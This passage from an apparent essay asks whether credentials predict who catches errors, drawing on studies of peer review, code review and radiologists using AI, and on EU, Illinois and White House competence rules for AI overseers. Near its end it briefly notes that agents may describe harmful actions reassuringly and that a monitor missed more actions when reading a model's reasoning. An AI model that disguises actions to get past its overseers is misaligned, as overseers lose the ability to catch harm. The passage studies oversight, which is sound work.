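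Younger reviewers did better in most of these studies. Callaham and Tercier suggest that younger reviewers may be more motivated and have fewer competing obligations. If so, companies that fill boards with people at the peak of their careers may be choosing members who have less time to read than younger candidates would.

Callaham and Tercier's study provides limited evidence about credentials for two reasons. The editors rated each review as a whole, so a long and courteous review could earn a 4 without catching the worst error. The journal also stops using people who regularly write bad reviews, so only 189 of the 2,856 reviews were unacceptable. Everyone in the study was a doctor or researcher whom the journal had judged good enough to keep, so the results don't suggest that people without that background, such as lawyers, could replace them.

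### Flaws in computer code

Software companies usually have one programmer check another's changes before using them. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review a change to a program for managing employees' holidays. Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers had planted one security flaw in the code but didn't mention security beforehand.

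For 80 participants, the flaw allowed SQL injection, an attack that textbooks cover. The program pasted user input into a database command, so an attacker could type in a command of their own. For the other 66, the program failed to reject negative numbers, so an employee who entered a purchase of minus five days of holiday would be paid for them instead of charged.

Of those who had the textbook flaw, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 (21%) of those who had the negative number. Carelessness can't explain the difference, because the two groups did about equally well at finding an ordinary bug that the researchers had planted as a check. After the researchers warned everyone that the code contained a security flaw, 60 of the 80 people who had missed theirs still couldn't find it.

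A payroll clerk would immediately understand the problem with minus five days but couldn't read the code. Four out of five developers missed the flaw even though they could read the code, so that ability was necessary but far from sufficient. Having seen the same kind of attack before helped. Braz and colleagues found that how often participants reviewed code also played a part. A résumé rarely records how often someone reviews code, and a "senior engineer" may do it every day or hardly ever.

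Votipka's University of Maryland dissertation examined how experts and non-experts look for security flaws. Both groups followed the same process, but they differed in the variety of security problems they had seen before. Twenty years spent on one kind of system could therefore prepare a reviewer less well than five years spent on many, although the twenty years look better on a résumé.

An earlier experiment, which Braz and colleagues cite, tested years of experience more directly. The researchers hired 30 developers to search a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate or effective. With 30 people, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience.

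Developers who reported more real flaws in that experiment also reported more false ones. A test that counts only the errors people catch therefore favours those who flag everything. Suppose one reviewer reports 20 problems, of which 5 are real, and another reports 5, of which 4 are real. The first has caught more, but management will soon stop listening to someone who is wrong three times out of four.

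### Adding a statistician

Some evidence is more encouraging about credentials. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of 22 randomised trials, found little evidence that training reviewers or giving them checklists improved reviews or papers. But in the two trials that added a reviewer with statistical expertise, the final papers improved.

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* describes a randomized trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. The journal sent each paper to two clinical reviewers as usual. It then divided the papers at random into four groups and sent two of the groups to a statistical reviewer as well. The 39 statistical reviewers were mainly senior experts in research methods and graduate statisticians, so an editor could have found most of them by reading résumés.

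The result conflicts less with the other studies than it first appears to. Clinicians know whether a treatment makes medical sense. The statistician added knowledge of whether the analysis supports the conclusion, which the other two reviewers mostly lacked. Callaham and Tercier, by contrast, compared emergency doctors with one another, and nearly all of them already knew the field.

Papers with a statistician had three reviewers instead of two, so the improvement may have come from the extra reviewer rather than from statistical expertise. The invented example of easy and hard errors suggests that a third clinician would have helped less than a statistician, but the trial's design can't confirm this. Both trials in the systematic review also took place at a single journal.

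*The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications* looked instead at retractions, where a journal withdraws a paper after publishing it. It found no evidence that specialist statistical reviewers were effective. Journals that used them had fewer retractions than journals that considered statistics irrelevant to their work, but so did journals that paid no special attention to statistics. Retractions, like recorded data breaches, are a poor measure because a conscientious journal may retract more papers, so the randomised trials deserve more weight.

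These studies suggest that reviewers need relevant knowledge to find errors. Someone who can't read code won't find a flaw in it, and a clinician may not see that an analysis is wrong. But rank, seniority and further qualifications are poor predictors of which knowledgeable reviewers will notice a particular error.

At the BMJ, reviewers trained in statistics or epidemiology wrote slightly better reviews on average, and Callaham and Tercier found a weak trend in the same direction. So a credential that closely matches the task may help a little even among qualified people. The claim that knowledge is necessary rests partly on common sense, because none of the planted-error studies gave the papers or code to people with no training.

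If nobody on a board understands how developers train AI models, adding one person who does could make a large difference. If five candidates have that understanding, the board shouldn't give much weight to which of them has the most impressive career.

### Lay and expert forecasts of replication

Lay people have also been tested on whether they can predict which published findings will replicate, meaning that they hold up when other researchers repeat the study. In 2018 Colin Camerer and other researchers repeated 21 social-science experiments and had people bet on the results in a market. According to an article on The Living Library, each trader started with $100 and every share began at 50 cents. A final price of 87 cents meant that the traders saw an 87% chance of success. They expected 63% of the studies to replicate, and 13 of the 21 (62%) did. They also gave higher odds to those 13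 than to the other eight.

Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology, including online workers and first-year psychology students, to predict whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. Those who read only a short description of each study were right 59% of the time. Those who were also told how strong the original evidence was, with a plain explanation such as "moderate evidence", were right 67% of the time.

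Markets of experts did better than this in four similar projects, correctly predicting 73% of 103 results, according to *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025). But the gap between 73% and 59% doesn't measure how much a doctorate helps, because the projects covered different sets of findings and traders could watch prices move before they settled on a view.

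A market also pools many opinions, which can greatly improve accuracy even if nobody in it knows more. If 101 people were each right 59% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. Real people share many of their mistakes, so the true gain is much smaller, but comparing a crowd of experts with individual lay people is still unfair.

The lay people had expert help too, since someone qualified had to write the short descriptions and work out how strong the evidence was. An AI system that criticises a safety report could help an overseer in the same way, but an overseer who can't check the criticism has to take it on trust, as these participants did.

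Marcoci and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving beginners and experienced people the same task. They used 100 claims from early COVID-19 papers that journals hadn't yet reviewed. The 98 experienced participants had more education and publications than the 88 beginners, and they did better on a quiz about statistics and research methods. Participants read the claims, made private estimates, discussed them in groups and then revised them.

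Other researchers tried to replicate some of the claims, and 29 of these attempts were large enough to count. The beginners correctly classified 69% of the claims they tested, and the experienced group 61%. The difference of about two claims wasn't statistically significant.

The task may have been too hard for these results to count against expertise. Since 19 of the 29 claims replicated, someone who predicted success every time would have been right 66% of the time. The beginners barely beat that, and the experienced group fell short of it. Neither group's estimates correlated significantly with the results, and a test on which everyone does about as well as a fixed guess can't show who is more competent.

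Highly qualified people can also do much worse than a coin toss. Marcoci and colleagues describe a survey in which experts, who had written an average of about 90 papers each, predicted whether replications of five cancer experiments on mice would find a significant effect in the same direction. They were right only 30% of the time. None of the experiments replicated, so the experts had mostly been too optimistic. The researchers had chosen these experts because they had published similar work, and such people may find it harder to believe that their field's results are wrong. Five experiments are too few to be sure, but an AI researcher who judges a former colleague's safety report could have the same bias.

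### How often AI safety researchers agree

When reviewers of AI safety research disagree, they often have no replication or planted error to show who was right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to test whether AI models can judge proposals for such research, so they first had to find out how much human researchers agree. They used an AI model to write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

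The table shows how often a researcher and someone in the other pair preferred the same one of two proposals. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Researchers with similar backgrounds who read the same proposals agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only where researchers felt strongly confident, and that increase could be due to chance because it rests on just 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

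To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. A more usual measure of agreement gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. No lay people took part, so the 77% measures how often experts agree with each other on fairly clear cases, not how well lay people can judge the proposals.

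The 77% also limits how well anyone could score on the test. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

For this to equal 0.77, p must be about 0.87. A perfect judge would therefore match a researcher's choice only about 87% of the time and be marked wrong otherwise. The 53% agreement on all proposals before discussion gives a p of only about 0.62.

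These figures could overstate the researchers' accuracy. All ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may have learned the same opinions. If they share a mistake, the calculation will count their agreement as accuracy.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work on other models. In 21%, they gave different weight to things like importance and novelty. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Better-qualified reviewers might know more of the earlier work and perhaps have sounder expectations, but people with doctorates can still misread a proposal.

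The researchers also worked quickly. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. More time would probably have reduced the misreadings, but not the differences over what is important.

Choosing between research proposals is also a different task from checking a finished safety report. Experts may never agree on whether a project is promising, since that is partly a matter of taste. But there is a definite answer to whether the 61% in Google's report counted shortcuts or only words about shortcuts, and two competent readers who saw the underlying data should agree on it. An overseer who consults a single safety researcher can trust the answer to such a question more than an opinion about which safety research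 a company should fund.

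## Professionals who check AI outputs

Many radiologists now read scans with an AI system's opinion on the same screen. Unlike the reviewers of papers and code, they have to decide whether to trust a machine, and researchers can hand them a wrong AI output and count how often they accept it. Experiments of this kind measure three different abilities:

- doing the task without AI
- gaining from AI advice, which means being more accurate with it than without it
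- catching AI errors, which means rejecting wrong advice without also rejecting much of the right advice

Using an AI can make a professional more accurate even if they never catch its mistakes. Suppose a doctor who reads 70% of scans correctly when working alone starts copying an AI that reads 85% correctly. The doctor's accuracy rises by 15 percentage points, but the doctor catches none of the AI's errors.

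### Which radiologists gained from AI

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, tested whether anything on a résumé predicts which radiologists benefit from AI assistance. They had 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients and give a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as a broken rib or pneumonia. Of them, 107 each read 30 cases with AI and 30 different cases without it. The other 33 each read 60 cases both with and without it, with two-week breaks between sessions.

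The right answer was the average estimate of five experienced chest specialists. If their average for the chance of pneumonia was 50% and a radiologist said 30%, the error was 20 percentage points. A radiologist's gain from AI was their average error without it minus their average error with it.

With so few cases per person, a lucky streak can look like a gain. The researchers therefore moved each radiologist's result towards the group average:

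estimated gain = w × observed gain + (1 − w) × average gain.

Here w is the real variance between radiologists divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to luck. If the two variances are equal, w is one half, and a radiologist who seemed to gain 2 points when the average gain was zero is estimated to have gained 1.

After this adjustment, AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point decrease, a substantial spread given that errors without AI ran from about 6 to 14 points. For the question of whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Across the group, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

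Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who gained and who lost. Yu and colleagues combined all three in a formula, fitted it to half of the radiologists and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Radiologists predicted to gain more gained 0.07 points, and those predicted to gain less gained 0.09. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but a hospital could not have used the formula to choose radiologists.

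Measured skill didn't significantly predict the gain from AI either when the researchers used separate cases to measure skill and gain. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, each extra point of error without AI appeared to bring 0.36 points of benefit. That result is misleading because a radiologist who has bad luck on the cases without AI looks both unskilled and, once the luck evens out, greatly helped by AI.

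Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were also more accurate with it, so a hospital that wants the most accurate readings should still choose the radiologists who are most accurate on their own.

The AI's errors had a clearer effect. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the specialists'. It rose by 1.5 points when the estimate was 20 to 40 points off, and by 17 when it was more than 80 points off. Overestimates did more harm than underestimates. Radiologists' error rose by 2.9 points when the AI's estimate was 20 to 40 points too high, but fell by 2.7 when it was too low by the same amount. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring from this how radiologists think, partly because cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people.

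That AI system is now outdated. It was a small image classifier that gave only probabilities, and because it barely helped the average radiologist, there was little improvement to predict from résumé credentials. Newer systems seem to help more. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 study of mammograms from 150 women, found that radiologists were more accurate on average with an approved system.

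Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, describes a July 2026 study in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists in the study towards that of breast specialists. A specialty on the résumé may therefore predict a smaller gain from a good AI system, because people without the specialty have more room to improve.

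### Experience when the AI is wrong

Yu and colleagues measured the first two abilities. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), came closer to measuring the third. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

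| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in the field, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They did much better than less experienced readers when the AI was wrong, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong, and there were only five of them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying these figures directly to clinics, because the AI was simulated and so many of its suggestions were wrong.

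How can experience matter here when it didn't in Yu's study? One reason is how often the AI was wrong. If it is wrong in a share e of cases, the figures in the table put the very experienced readers ahead of the inexperienced ones by

2.6 + 23.1e

percentage points. In the experiment e was 30%, which gives a lead of 9.5 points. If e were 2%, the lead would be 3.1 points, and nearly all of it would come from cases where the AI was right. Yu and colleagues averaged over mostly good advice. Their data contain 371 judgements where the AI was more than 80 points off, against 176,130 where it was within 20.

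The two studies also measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues had no readings without AI, so their very experienced group may have been better at reading mammograms rather than harder to mislead. Yu and colleagues measured how far each person moved from their own starting point. Experience could easily improve a person's final answer without changing how much the AI affects it.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, supplied the missing baseline of unaided performance. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these without AI but only 39% with it. Most of the readers would have met a hiring requirement of ten years' experience.

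Taib's team also tracked readers' eyes. Readers fixed their gaze less often on the cancers the AI had missed, and Pesapane thinks this explains the drop. But the rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second, which seems too small a change to account for so many missed cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and persuaded themselves it wasn't one.

Oddly, the AI's false alarms made readers more accurate, raising the share of these normal cases they correctly cleared from 21% to 39%. The AuntMinnie trade report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers had marked as suspicious on their own. The AI also flagged it, but with scores no higher than 35 out of 100, and only two readers then marked it. The low scores may have reassured them.

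Experience may protect people better against false alarms than against omissions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers rated brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without AI, but only 7 times out of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times out of 30 both with and without AI. An expert can examine and dismiss a finding the AI flags, but when the AI misses a lesion, it flags nothing for the expert to examine.

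If the same is true of AI safety reports, a problem that a developer leaves out will get past an experienced overseer more easily than one it exaggerates. This is a guess based on very small studies, and Yu's result on overestimates is evidence against it.

A narrow credential was a useful measure in another small study. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on breast images. In cases of cancer, wrong AI outputs nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees, while the accuracy of those who had completed a rotation in breast imaging stayed about the same. Part of the difference was skill at reading the images, since the early-stage trainees chose the right category for only 44% of cancers even when the AI was right. But a completed rotation appears on a résumé, and this one matched the task almost exactly.

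### Explanations and training

Newer AI systems can explain their advice in words, which ought to make errors easier to catch. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) tested this on 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly gave them no AI advice, a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The advice came from GPT-4, which was already old when the paper came out.

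Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked without AI. The gain was 5.0 points for those who saw only a diagnosis and 2.5 points for those who saw a list of possible diagnoses, but neither was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct the AI's errors.

The paper's figures only partly support this. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only a diagnosis, so the reasoning made them no better at catching errors. Showing the reasoning did better only than showing the list of five diagnoses, where radiologists accepted a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. People may assume the list is complete and stop considering other diagnoses.

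Some of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this difference, but not in an analysis limited to cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The AI alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it.

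The benefit to overall accuracy was broadly similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years in the field, but the comparison does not cover who rejected wrong advice.

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, showed six breast radiologists 200 mammograms. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it before making their own reading, and abandoned a correct answer in 61 of 180 when they saw it afterwards. Visual explanations, in the form of heatmaps showing what had influenced the AI, roughly halved both rates. The least experienced radiologists were the easiest to mislead.

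Pesapane now advises trainees to form their own view before looking at the AI's. That is sensible, but the difference between 65 and 61 suggests it won't help much.

Training can improve one ability without improving another. In He, Li and colleagues' *Tool and Tutor?* (2025), 336 second-year medical students learned to recognise lung cancer and then judged 30 chest scans. Half trained on AI-annotated cases, and half of each group had the AI's help during the test. The researchers checked the answers against tissue samples or three years of follow-up, a better standard than radiologists' opinions.

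This experiment measured all three abilities. Students who had trained with AI did better when they later worked alone, so they had improved at the task. They also followed good advice more often, departing from it in 15.5% of cases, compared with 22.8% for the other students who had AI help. But they were no more likely to reject wrong advice (65.5% compared with 66.7%). A certificate for this course would be decent evidence that its holder can use the AI, but no evidence that they catch more of its errors.

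### Overseers who reject too much

An overseer can also fail by being too sceptical. In a Swedish trial with about 55,000 women, an AI system acted as a third reader beside two radiologists. The trade site DOTmed reports that clinicians called the woman back in 4.6% of cases that only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of cases that only one radiologist had flagged, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate.

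The EU's AI Act requires competent human overseers partly to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals do prevent it. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay.

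Some professionals worked alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals mostly ignored both systems. Even when the AI's grades for two applicants were far apart, they chose the one it graded higher only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Yet the generic AI still skewed their choices towards men, whereas professionals without AI had leaned towards women. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but a nationality bias remained.

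People can disregard most of an AI system's recommendations and still absorb its bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

The experiment is a harsh test because it gave participants no reason to oversee the AI. They earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and most would have maximized their earnings by obeying the AI, even the discriminatory one. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Sterz and colleagues would say that these professionals lacked fitting intentions.

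The participants were well qualified on paper, as 94% had a university education, 44% had more than five years' experience and 55% often used decision-support software. The researchers measured how far participants followed advice and how discrimination changed. They didn't test whether the more experienced participants resisted the biased AI better, so the study provides little evidence about which credentials help.

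### AI literacy and overconfidence

Overseers may need to know about AI rather than about medicine or hiring. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people in the United States answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. An earlier sample without AI averaged 9.5, and the AI alone averaged 13.7.

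People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, about 57% of those with above-average technical understanding would also be above average in overconfidence. Fernandes and colleagues stress that the effect is small. The other two parts of their literacy scale, critical appraisal and practical use, had no significant link to overconfidence, and none of the three parts predicted how many questions people got right.

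The literacy scores came from a questionnaire in which people rated themselves. Someone who exaggerates what they know about AI will probably exaggerate their test score too, which could produce the correlation even if real knowledge of AI does no harm. But a résumé that claims "AI expertise" is also a self-rating, so the study is a better guide to people who say they understand AI than to those who actually do.

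In a second experiment, 452 people could earn a bonus for accurately estimating their scores, but they still overestimated them, according to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*. Both experiments measured the gain from AI and how well people judged their own results, but not how many of the AI's errors they caught. Overseers need to judge their own results well to know when to ask for help.

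### From single outputs to a frontier developer

Someone who approves an AI agent's actions one at a time does nearly the same job as these radiologists. Both review many outputs, most of them fine, and must notice the rare bad one. If anything, the agent's overseer has the harder task, because serious errors may be far rarer than in the experiments, which makes it easier for attention to drift, and the agent may describe a harmful action in a reassuring way. Anthropic's automated monitor flagged far fewer of a model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning. The radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning accepted wrong answers as often as those who saw almost no reasoning.

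The comparison is much weaker for a director or regulator who oversees the whole company. A radiologist can check the AI's opinion against the scan, but a director reading a safety report has only the equivalent of the opinion. A biopsy can settle whether a patient has cancer, but no similar test settles whether a model is safe to release. Directors do have more time, since they can spend days on one report instead of minutes on one image.

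Yu and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure how each radiologist responds to the particular AI system, on cases like those they will see, instead of guessing from the radiologist's background. A company could test the people who approve its agents' actions in a similar way, by planting bad actions among good ones and counting how many bad ones they catch and how many good ones they block. To test directors, it would first need a set of safety reports with known faults, which nobody seems to have assembled.

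## Competence rules for AI overseers and auditors

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now require AI overseers and auditors to be competent, but several of their rules let the company being overseen decide who is competent. No current law requires people to catch planted faults before they may oversee an AI system.

### Overseers under the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for loans. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. An overseer has to be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own automation bias, override an output and stop the system. A developer can meet these requirements without knowing who the overseers will be.

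Article 26 requires a company that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The Act doesn't define the necessary competence or name any degree, exam or certificate. In practice the employer decides who is competent, and its decision stands unless a regulator or court reviews it. The authority requirement is still an improvement on most credentials, because it covers part of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

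The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed these duties. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, they now apply to uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The EU delayed the duties partly because the outside bodies that must assess some of these systems weren't ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market in December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that buys credit-scoring software in 2027 and never substantially modifies it may therefore never have to show that its overseer is competent.

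Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to companies that build or use AI, whatever the risk. It used to require them to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, with no sufficient level specified. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that employers don't have to guarantee that each individual reaches a certain standard. *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a change from a duty to achieve a result to a duty to make an effort, which overstates it a little, since companies previously only had to do their best.

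The AI Act's literacy requirement never called for a certificate. Before the amendment, CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* advised companies to keep records of training sessions and workshops instead, though such records are good evidence only of attendance.

### Outside experts under the EU AI Act

The Act sets stricter requirements for outside assessors. Some high-risk systems need approval from one, called a notified body. Under Article 31, its staff must have "experience and knowledge" of the relevant types of AI, and it must be independent of the companies it assesses. A national authority checks both requirements before designating the body. Since July, designations have used a fixed set of codes for types of AI system, and a body designated for one type can't assess another. This is sensible, since the credentials that did best in earlier studies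 were mostly those that closely matched the task.

Article 68 sets up a scientific panel to advise the EU's AI Office on general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build. The panel can also alert the Office to dangerous models. Members need up-to-date expertise in AI, independence from every AI provider, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The European Commission, which selects them, can look for expertise in a list of publications and for conflicts in a declaration of interests, but diligence is much harder to judge from documents.

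### Illinois and the White House accord

With SB 315, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Each year an auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law and assess its internal controls.

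The auditor must have "demonstrated competence". In Skadden's summary, this includes technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by Latham & Watkins, describes a weaker requirement of experience employing or contracting with people who have that expertise. If Latham & Watkins is right, an accounting firm might qualify because it has hired specialists before, even if its own partners have never examined a model. Neither law firm describes a test of competence, though the word "demonstrated" suggests one.

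The law also restricts financial interests between developer and auditor. But DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports, though developers must keep them while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward. If an auditor misses something serious, outsiders may not find out, which would make it very hard to learn which kinds of auditor do well.

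Under the White House accord of September 2026, developers should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside "auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these people (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

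The pledge is voluntary, and the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also gave themselves until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so an auditor could arrive a month before those standards exist.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from such a rule, but the gap is real. Desai also makes a fair point against relying on any single credential. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, and neither background qualifies someone to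 assess everything.

### Standards and certificates for auditors

Companies can already pay a certification body to audit their AI management system, meaning their policies and procedures for developing or using AI. In July 2025 the International Organization for Standardization and its sister organisation for electrical standards published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for these certification bodies (ISO, 2025). It has sections on general and specific technical competence and on how staff demonstrate knowledge and experience. It also has rules on how long an audit should take. The time rules are welcome, since patent examiners approved more weak applications when they had less time for each.

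*BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), published by Britain's standards body, BSI, adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for all certification bodies. The older standard requires a competent evaluator to watch new auditors carry out an audit. This requirement is closer to a test of performance than any of the other rules. But the evaluator doesn't know how many faults the client has, so an auditor who misses one may still look competent. And a company with excellent procedures can still release a dangerous model.

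In 2025, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, also launched a certificate for individuals called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates needed an existing qualification in auditing or accounting, such as ISACA's certificate for information systems auditors, which requires an exam and several years of experience. They then had two and a half hours to answer 90 multiple-choice questions on AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques.

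The exam may well be useful, since tests of job knowledge predict performance in ordinary jobs at least as well as work samples do. But no one appears to have published a study of whether people who hold this certificate find more faults in AI systems than people who don't.

| Rule | What it accepts as proof | Who judges it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 (overseers) | The employer's word | The company using the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
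| AI Act, Article 4 (literacy) | The employer's word, usually with training records | The company building or using AI | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 31 (assessment bodies) | Experience and knowledge of staff | A national authority | August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 68 (scientific panel) | Research record, degrees and experience | The European Commission | August 2025 |
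| Illinois SB 315 | Experience, possibly through hired specialists | At first, the developer | January 2028 at the earliest |
| White House accord | The developer's word | The developer | 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Knowledge, experience and an observed audit | The certification body | July 2025 |
| Advanced in AI Audit | An earlier qualification and an exam | ISACA | 2025 |

Article 14 is not in the table because it covers the system's design. None of the rules requires a particular degree or a count of the faults a person catches.

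### The case for a fixed credential, and against

A lawmaker who distrusts the employer's word could require a fixed credential, which is easy to check with a phone call to the issuing body. This requirement is also hard to manipulate for a particular appointment. A company that only has to find someone with "the necessary competence" can appoint a compliant manager and defend the choice afterwards, which it can't do if the law requires a professional licence that the manager lacks.

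A credential can also exclude people who know nothing about the work. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants would make good overseers, and 30 of those 40 hold a certificate, as do 15 of the other 60. An employer who picks any applicant at random has a 40% chance of choosing a good overseer. Picking at random from only the certificate holders raises that chance to 67% (30 of 45).

That is a big improvement, but the invented certificate is unusually good. Its correlation with being a good overseer is 0.49, higher than the revised figure for any hiring method in the earlier table. If the correlation were 0.07, as it is for years of experience, the chance would rise only from 40% to 44%. Even the good certificate excludes ten people who would have done the job well, and a third of the people it admits are unsuitable.

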